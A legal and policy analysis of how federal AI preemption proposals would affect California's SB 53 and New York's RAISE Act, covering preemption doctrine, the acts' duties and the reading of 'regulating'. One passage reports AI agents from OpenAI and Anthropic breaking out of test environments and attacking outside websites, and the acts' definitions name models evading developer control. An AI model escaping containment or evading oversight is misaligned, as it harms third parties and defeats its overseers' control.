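# How federal AI preemption proposals would apply to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

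## Federal preemption and the proposals made since 2025

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. American states can regulate most things, including artificial intelligence, without permission from Congress, and California, New York and, most recently, Illinois have passed laws aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Congress has passed no equivalent. Since the spring of 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed a series of measures that would block state AI laws or make them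 expensive to keep, but none that would override these two laws had become law by the start of December 2026.

The main argument for displacing state law is the cost of complying with many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made the opposing case at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, arguing that states stepped in because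 Congress had not acted and that their experiments give federal lawmakers something to copy (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution and valid federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. Valid federal law therefore prevails over conflicting state law. To decide whether a conflict exists, courts look at what Congress enacted.

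In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop states from policing airline fare advertising under state consumer-protection laws. The statute does not mention advertising, but the Court read "related to" broadly enough to cover it. Much of the argument over AI preemption concerns single words because they can determine which state laws are displaced.

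Federal law can also preempt a state law without such a clause if the two conflict. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules required makers of generic drugs to use the same warning label as the brand-name product, while patients argued that state law required a stronger warning. The companies could not comply with both on their own, so the patients' claims failed. Courts also find a conflict where a state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. This test is looser, and its outcome depends a good deal on how a judge describes the purpose of the federal statute.

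Field preemption, the broadest kind, occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones identical to its own. Arizona made it a state crime for immigrants not to carry the registration papers that federal law required, and the Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) because alien registration was a federal field.

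The AI bills rely on express preemption clauses. At the December panel, Alan Butler instead proposed a strong federal law that would leave direct conflicts with state law to ordinary conflict preemption. Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has opposed every preemption move since late 2025. His approach would probably displace little of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company that must report the same incident to both California and the federal government can do both, though with more paperwork.

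Federal law can also set either a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so employers in California must pay the state's higher minimum. A ceiling displaces stricter state laws as well. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that it preempted California's rules on how slaughterhouses must treat pigs that cannot walk. A federal law can also displace state laws without replacing them. The first of the AI proposals would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without imposing any federal duty on developers.

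Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), courts have assumed that Congress does not override the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Where a clause has two plausible readings, this presumption against preemption favours the one that saves the state law. It is doubtful whether the presumption still applies to clauses that expressly preempt state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an express clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code preempted a Puerto Rican law allowing the island's public utilities to restructure their debts. The Court wrote that where a statute has such a clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" but look to the clause's plain wording.

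Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how far *Franklin* limits the presumption against preemption. Several have dropped the presumption in all express-preemption cases. The Third Circuit, in a 2018 case about a hip implant, kept it for claims in areas that states have historically governed, reasoning that *Franklin* had not involved such a claim. A judge applying a federal AI preemption clause to SB 53 could therefore use the presumption or not, and the choice would matter most where the clause is vague. If the plain wording controls, as *Franklin* held, a sponsor's statement that a bill is meant to reach or spare SB 53 also carries little weight against the words Congress passed.

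### What a president or an agency can do without Congress

Congress can displace a state law by statute, but a federal agency can do so only with power that Congress has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also declared that states could not write replacements. A federal appeals court threw out that declaration in 2019 because the commission had no statutory authority for it, and California's net neutrality law later survived the industry's challenge.

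On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to invite comment on a draft policy statement under which state laws such as Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The word "impliedly" means the FTC is claiming a conflict with a statute Congress has already passed, without relying on a preemption clause. A policy statement lacks the force of law, and a court would decide for itself whether the conflict exists.

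An executive order has even less reach, because it instructs federal officials and cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, relies on suing states and withholding money from them. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Each suit needs an existing legal ground, such as a conflicting federal statute, the First Amendment, or the constitutional limit on state laws that burden interstate commerce. The state law stays in force until a court rules against it.

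A lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote the act before any court decided either case. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements.

The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. This money goes to purposes other than building networks. A state can keep its law and forgo the money. Congress used a similar condition in 1984, when it got states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway funds. The spending power belongs to Congress, so an agency that adds a condition Congress did not write risks a separate lawsuit.

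The federal government can also put pressure on states without legal action. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it considered Fiefia's frontier AI bill, HB 286, "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The bill's main requirements, a public safety plan and incident reports, were much like those of SB 53.

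### The proposals from May 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Text | Type | Reach | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium, section 43201(c) of H.R. 1 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | House passed it; Senate struck the AI provision 99–1 on 1 July 2025 |
| June 2025 | Senate compromise (Blackburn and Cruz) | Draft amendment tied to federal broadband money | Five-year pause with wider exceptions | Blackburn abandoned it within days |
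| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Presidential order | Lawsuits and funding limits aimed at "onerous" state AI laws | In effect; displaces no state law by itself |
| March 2026 | Senator Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft of a bill | State law on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, among other subjects | Not enacted |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | One "minimally burdensome national standard" | No legal force |
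| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | Three-year bar on state laws about AI development | Sponsors split up the draft; bar not enacted |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | House bill | Bars new state duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Not enacted; referred to two committees |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revised outline | Summary of a planned rewrite | Displaces only state laws weaker than the bill | No bill text by 29 November |

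The 2025 attempts depended on attaching preemption to bills that Congress had to pass for other reasons. H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but has to concern federal money, so senators changed the House's outright ban into a condition on broadband grants. Accounts differ on which version the Senate removed from the bill. *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a five-year pause, while Broadband Breakfast describes the ten-year moratorium. The ten-year version seems likelier, because Senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned the five-year deal before the vote.

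In November, Republicans again circulated preemption language, this time for the annual defense authorization bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise soon announced that the bill would not include it. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie, writing for a campaign group that had fought the measure, credits a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders. The executive order followed within days.

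The 2026 proposals were bills that included federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption. Accounts of the bill's effect on SB 53 conflicted. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave Illinois's law and similar ones alone. In the Examiner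 article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the package. Eleven bills went through the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office says the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in response to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. According to the office, the clause now covers only the catastrophic-risk issues the federal rules address and leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement to the states. Public Knowledge now supports the bill. The narrower clause would still cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both laws address catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) states that the clause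 is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn that ceiling into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. With a floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. It is not obvious how a court should rank a state law that sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but requires fewer types of incidents to be reported.

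### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse when the new one convenes on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced if it has not passed by then. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a combined bill on the House floor in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the text.

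Democratic control makes a federal ceiling harder to pass, but passing a floor would still be difficult. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need Republican votes and, in practice, probably Trump's signature. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, similarly argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

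The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was the remaining bill to which the old Congress could add preemption. The amendments that Lau and colleagues describe would tighten controls on AI chip exports, an idea that both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported. The text was not final at the start of December, so a late attempt to add preemption, as in 2025, was still possible. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

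## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and of whom

SB 53 and the RAISE Act share most of their wording because New York rewrote its law in 2026 to follow California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment, S. 8828, on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the whole 2025 article with a new one, sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law, so descriptions of the act written in 2025 can be misleading. S. 8828 takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026), whereas the 2025 version would have taken effect 90 days after it became law.

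SB 53, Chapter 138 of California's 2025 statutes, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), it added developers' duties to the Business and Professions Code, whistleblower rules to the Labor Code, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute to the Government Code. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted bill in full. Its wording on the publication duties matches the codified section in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

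California does not appear to have changed SB 53 in 2026. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) lists no amendment to it among the 22 major privacy and AI bills Newsom signed. Among the new laws, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence rules from 2029. As summarised there, neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verifier or auditor.

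Newsom wanted SB 53 strengthened. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies reported in November. By 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026), but none had passed and a new Legislature was due to take over on 7 December.

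### Which models and companies the laws cover

Both acts define a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can become a frontier model after its original training.

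A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A company is therefore covered during its first large training run, before it has a product. The definition also depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". That wording seems to leave out a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model, although the rule for counting a model's operations includes the original training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the New York act as excluding companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

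The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither act limits the figure to revenue from AI or from the state. A small laboratory controlled by a large corporation counts as large because the corporation is an affiliate. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not, because investment is not revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the threshold in SB 53 was originally $100 million and was raised to address opponents' concerns.

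Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each model they release, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in each act covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under either clause for violating these requirements.

The exemptions differ more than the definitions do. New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" (section 1425), which would include almost any model sold nationally. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. SB 53 has no location clause or university exemption. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or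 where federal law preempts it. The preemption exception adds little, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect.

The 10^26 figure could quickly become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must align its recommendations with any federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the Legislature removed that power.

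### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two acts define catastrophic risk in the same way, and a danger has to meet two conditions. The first is scale: there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second is what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of the following:

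- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, help with a chemical or biological weapon counts only if the harm could reach one of the casualty or damage figures. The CalMatters summary instead lists these weapons as an alternative to those figures.

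The definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. If a model helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, no single incident would reach the threshold. A medical chatbot whose bad advice injured a hundred patients would probably fall outside the definition too, because bad advice is not on the list. Both acts also exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The framework and the risk assessments use this definition, so neither act deals with discrimination, privacy or child safety as such.

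### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on its website. Both acts list the same ten subjects, and the developer has to describe:

1. how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
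3. the mitigations it applies in response to those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. how it updates the framework, and when it considers a model "substantially modified";
7. the security that protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
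8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all of this out;
10. how it handles catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. On the fifth subject, a company could arguably satisfy California by saying that it uses no outside evaluators. New York's wording calls for a fuller explanation, but what it requires is still a description. Neither act specifies where a developer must set its thresholds or which mitigations it must use.

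Both acts then require the developer to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if it doesn't. According to the findings in both acts, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the acts make an existing practice a legal obligation. This also gives a company a reason to promise less, because it is easier to prove that a developer broke a precise commitment, such as a rule against releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test, than a promise to weigh the risks with care. The required subjects limit how vague a framework can be, because a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" also faces a penalty.

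Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore loosen its own rules if it explains why, and the public may not learn of the change for up to a month. Neither act defines a material change or requires anyone to approve one.

### The transparency report

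Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use, if any.

Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A developer can put all this in a system card or model card, the document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

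The sixth subject a large developer must cover in its framework is how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce the report, but they do not have to write a framework, and neither act gives them a test for "substantially modified".

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore run a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. But a large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it. These summaries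 are exempt from public-records laws.

A developer may redact its framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer initially decides what is necessary. Neither act expressly lets the state inspect the unredacted version, though an attorney general investigating a violation would presumably ask for it.

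### Safety standards and licences

Neither act sets a maximum level of risk for a model, names a test that it must pass, or lets the state block a release because a model is dangerous. A large developer could find a serious chance of catastrophe in its own assessment, release the model anyway and comply with both acts, as long as its framework allowed the release and its published summary was truthful. The Legislature comes close to acknowledging this in SB 53's findings, where it gives transparency as its intent and adds that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

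The history of the two laws supports this reading. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency in place of regulatory control. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the California State Assembly analysis lists that requirement among the provisions dropped from the bill. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a safety standard that barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment does not contain that rule. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

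In November 2026, officials proposed changing California's law so that the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, require independent testing, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If California enacts these changes, a federal clause that preempts safety standards but not disclosure rules would affect the state much more than it would today.

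New York's law is closer to a licensing scheme than California's. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the programme's running costs. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contact people, plus any other information the state requires. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the reported information or the model's ownership changes. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

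The RAISE Act's filing requirement is closer to a business registration than to a licence, because the filing does not depend on whether the model is safe and the act contains no grounds for refusing it. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, is in charge. It opened an online portal in November and directs large developers to register by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). DIGIT also has rulemaking power that its California counterpart lacks. Under section 1429 it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review those frameworks, The Paypers reports, but the act does not require developers to wait for the result.

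### The remaining duties and the full list of provisions

Both acts also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only California's act protects whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. These protections apply to any foundation model, including one below the 10^26 threshold, and employees can sue to enforce them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

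In the table, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means only large frontier developers. SB 53 section numbers refer to the Business and Professions Code unless marked "Lab." (Labor Code) or "Gov." (Government Code). "Sec. 5" refers to a section of the bill itself.

| Provision | Applies to | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | All | 22757.11; Lab. 1107 | 1420 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large | 22757.12(a) | 1421(1) |
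| Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Large | 22757.12(b) | 1421(2) |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | All | 22757.12(c)(1) | 1421(3)(a) |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large | 22757.12(c)(2) | 1421(3)(b) |
| System or model card can serve as the report | All | 22757.12(c)(3) | 1421(3)(c) |
| Encouragement to match or exceed best practice | All | 22757.12(c)(4) | None |
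| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large | 22757.12(d) | 1422(2)(a) |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | All; part for large only | 22757.12(e) | 1421(4) |
| Redactions; keep originals for five years | All | 22757.12(f) | 1421(5) |
| Channel for incident reports | State | 22757.13(a) | 1422(1) |
| Confidential channel for internal-use summaries | State | 22757.13(b) | 1422(2) |
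| Report critical safety incidents | All | 22757.13(c): 15 days | 1422(3): 72 hours |
| Report imminent danger to life within 24 hours | All | 22757.13(c)(2) | 1422(3)(b) |
| Review incident reports | State | 22757.13(d) | 1422(4) |
| Share reports with other authorities | State | 22757.13(e) | 1422(5) |
| Exemption from public-records law | State | 22757.13(f) | 1422(6) |
| Annual report on incidents | State | 22757.13(g): from 2027 | 1422(7): from 2028 |
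| Accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules | State, all | 22757.13(h)–(j) | 1422(8)–(10) |
| Annual advice on updating definitions | State | 22757.14(a)–(c) | None; 1422(7) report may recommend changes to the act |
| Annual report on whistleblower cases | State | 22757.14(d) | None |
| Civil penalties, in suits by the attorney general | Large | 22757.15: up to $1 million each | 1427(1): up to $1 million, then $3 million |
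| No private right to sue under the act | Everyone | None; only the attorney general can recover penalties under 22757.15(b) | 1427(2) |
| Developer may argue that someone else is responsible | Large | None | 1427(3) |
| Lost share value is not property damage | All | 22757.16; Lab. 1107.2 | 1423 |
| Ban on silencing or punishing whistleblowers | All | Lab. 1107.1(a)–(b) | None |
| Whistleblowers may use the state hotline | Employees | Lab. 1107.1(c) | None |
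| Notify staff of whistleblower rights | All | Lab. 1107.1(d) | None |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large | Lab. 1107.1(e) | None |
| Whistleblowers' court remedies | Employees | Lab. 1107.1(f)–(j) | None |
| Plan for CalCompute, once funded | State | Gov. 11546.8 | None |
| File a disclosure statement to operate in the state | Large | None | 1428(1)–(3) |
| Pay a share of the programme's costs | Large | None | 1428(4) |
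| Penalties for failing to file or pay | Large | None | 1428(5) |
| Public list of registered developers | State | None | 1428(6) |
| Power to make rules and add reporting duties | State | None; limited power in 22757.13(h) | 1429 |
| Limit to models with a link to the state | All | None | 1425 |
| Exemption for academic research and Empire AI | Exempt bodies | None | 1426 |
| Duties add to those under other laws | All | Sec. 5(c) | 1424 |
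| Rest of the act survives if a court strikes part | Courts | Sec. 5(a) | S. 8828, section 4 |
| Courts to read the act liberally | Courts | Sec. 5(b) | None |
| Gives way to conflicting federal contracts | All | Sec. 5(d) | None |
| Gives way where federal law preempts it | All | Sec. 5(e) | None |
| Displaces local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risk | Local governments | Sec. 5(f) | None |
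| Effective date | All | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 (S. 8828, sections 3 and 5) |

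## Whether a law about developers is a law "regulating" AI models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish documents, report incidents and avoid misleading people, but neither limits what a model may do. The House moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, so its effect on the two acts would have depended on whether imposing disclosure duties on a company counts as regulating the models it makes. No court decided this, because the Senate removed the moratorium from H.R. 1. The same question would arise under any federal provision that defines the state laws it bars by the technology they regulate.

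### The clause in its two versions

The first version appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

The House reworded the clause before passing the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In the passed text (Congressional Record, 2025), the ban covers state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the same three kinds of technology, now with the words "entered into interstate commerce" added. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* noted that the House also exempted state laws imposing criminal penalties. That exemption would not have covered either act's publication and reporting duties, which carry civil penalties.

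Both versions define an AI model as "a software component of an information system" that turns defined inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". This definition easily covers both frontier models and spam filters. The committee defined an AI system as "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on AI. The House dropped "software" and "application" from that list. The deletion makes little difference to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws are about models, which the House version still defines as software components. An automated decision system is a computational process whose score, classification or recommendation influences or replaces a human decision.

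All of these definitions describe technology. Neither version defines or mentions developers, and the argument that the two acts would have escaped preemption starts from that omission.

### The argument that the two laws escape

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their duties on a "frontier developer", which will almost always be a company. California's legislature described its subject the same way in section 5(f) of SB 53, which displaces local rules on "the regulation of frontier developers" in managing catastrophic risk. Congress could have barred state laws regulating AI developers, but the House wrote "models" and "systems" instead.

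The acts' requirements also support the argument. Their main duties are to publish, to report and not to mislead. A company that met these duties could train the same model on the same data and release it on the same day as it would without SB 53. On this view, a law regulates a model when it controls how someone builds the model or what the model does. A state ban on chatbots giving medical advice would qualify, as would the unreasonable-risk standard in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The argument likens the two current acts to a requirement that a drug company disclose its political donations, which regulates the company but not its drugs.

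The argument that these laws regulate developers rather than models is weakest where it relies on who has to obey them. Every law binds people or organisations. An emissions limit for cars binds carmakers, but it still regulates cars. If a law escaped the moratorium simply because its duties fell on a company, the moratorium would have blocked nothing, and courts avoid readings that leave a statute without effect.

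Coverage under the two acts also depends on models. A company becomes a frontier developer only by working on a model above the 10^26 threshold, so a much richer company with no such model has no duties under either act. The $500 million revenue test concerns the company itself, but it applies only to companies that already meet the model test. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes the law in terms of both companies and models. It refers to duties on "the largest AI companies" and to transparency requirements for "safety plans on the most advanced AI models".

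A constitutional objection to the moratorium, raised for a different purpose, also weakens the distinction between companies and models. On 20 May 2025, a bipartisan group of members of the California Legislature (2025), including Wiener, wrote to House leaders that the clause was probably invalid under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting because Congress cannot order state legislatures not to legislate. Congress can still preempt state law through a statute that is best read as regulating private parties. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act, which it read as giving airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules.

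To survive *Murphy*, the moratorium would have needed a similar reading, one that gave someone a right to be free of state AI regulation. A model cannot hold that right, so it would have to belong to the companies that build and use models. It is hard to read a clause that protects developers as unrelated to laws about developers. This is only an indirect guide to what "regulating" means, but courts prefer readings that keep a statute constitutional.

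The claim that the laws only require developers to publish, report and not mislead is mostly accurate. It omits SB 53's requirement that a large developer "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and New York's requirement that a large developer file a disclosure statement before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state. The harder dispute is over the meaning of "regulating", and the Supreme Court has interpreted similar verbs in other statutes.

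### What the Supreme Court has made of similar words

*Morales v. Trans World Airlines* is the usual authority for reading preemption clauses broadly, because the Court read "relating to" in the Airline Deregulation Act to cover any law with a connection to fares. SB 53 would have little chance of surviving a moratorium on laws "relating to" AI models, because a published risk assessment of a model plainly relates to that model.

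The House used the verb "regulate", which *Morales* treats as narrower than the airline act's "relating to". The states argued that the act only stopped them from setting fares and routes themselves. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that if Congress had meant something that limited, it would have forbidden states to "regulate rates, routes, and services". This passage is probably the best single piece of case law for the two acts. But the remark was made in passing, and the Court did not need to define the limits of "regulate".

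Other parts of *Morales* are less helpful to the states. The fare-advertising guidelines at issue mostly governed what an airline had to disclose, but the Court considered their practical effect and found that controlling how airlines advertised fares would affect the fares. A judge could reason similarly that requiring a developer to publish a summary of its biology tests will lead it to run more tests or hold a model back. That effect is less certain than it was with airlines, because a developer can publish an alarming summary and release the model unchanged, while a rule on fare advertising applies directly to how an airline sells a discounted ticket.

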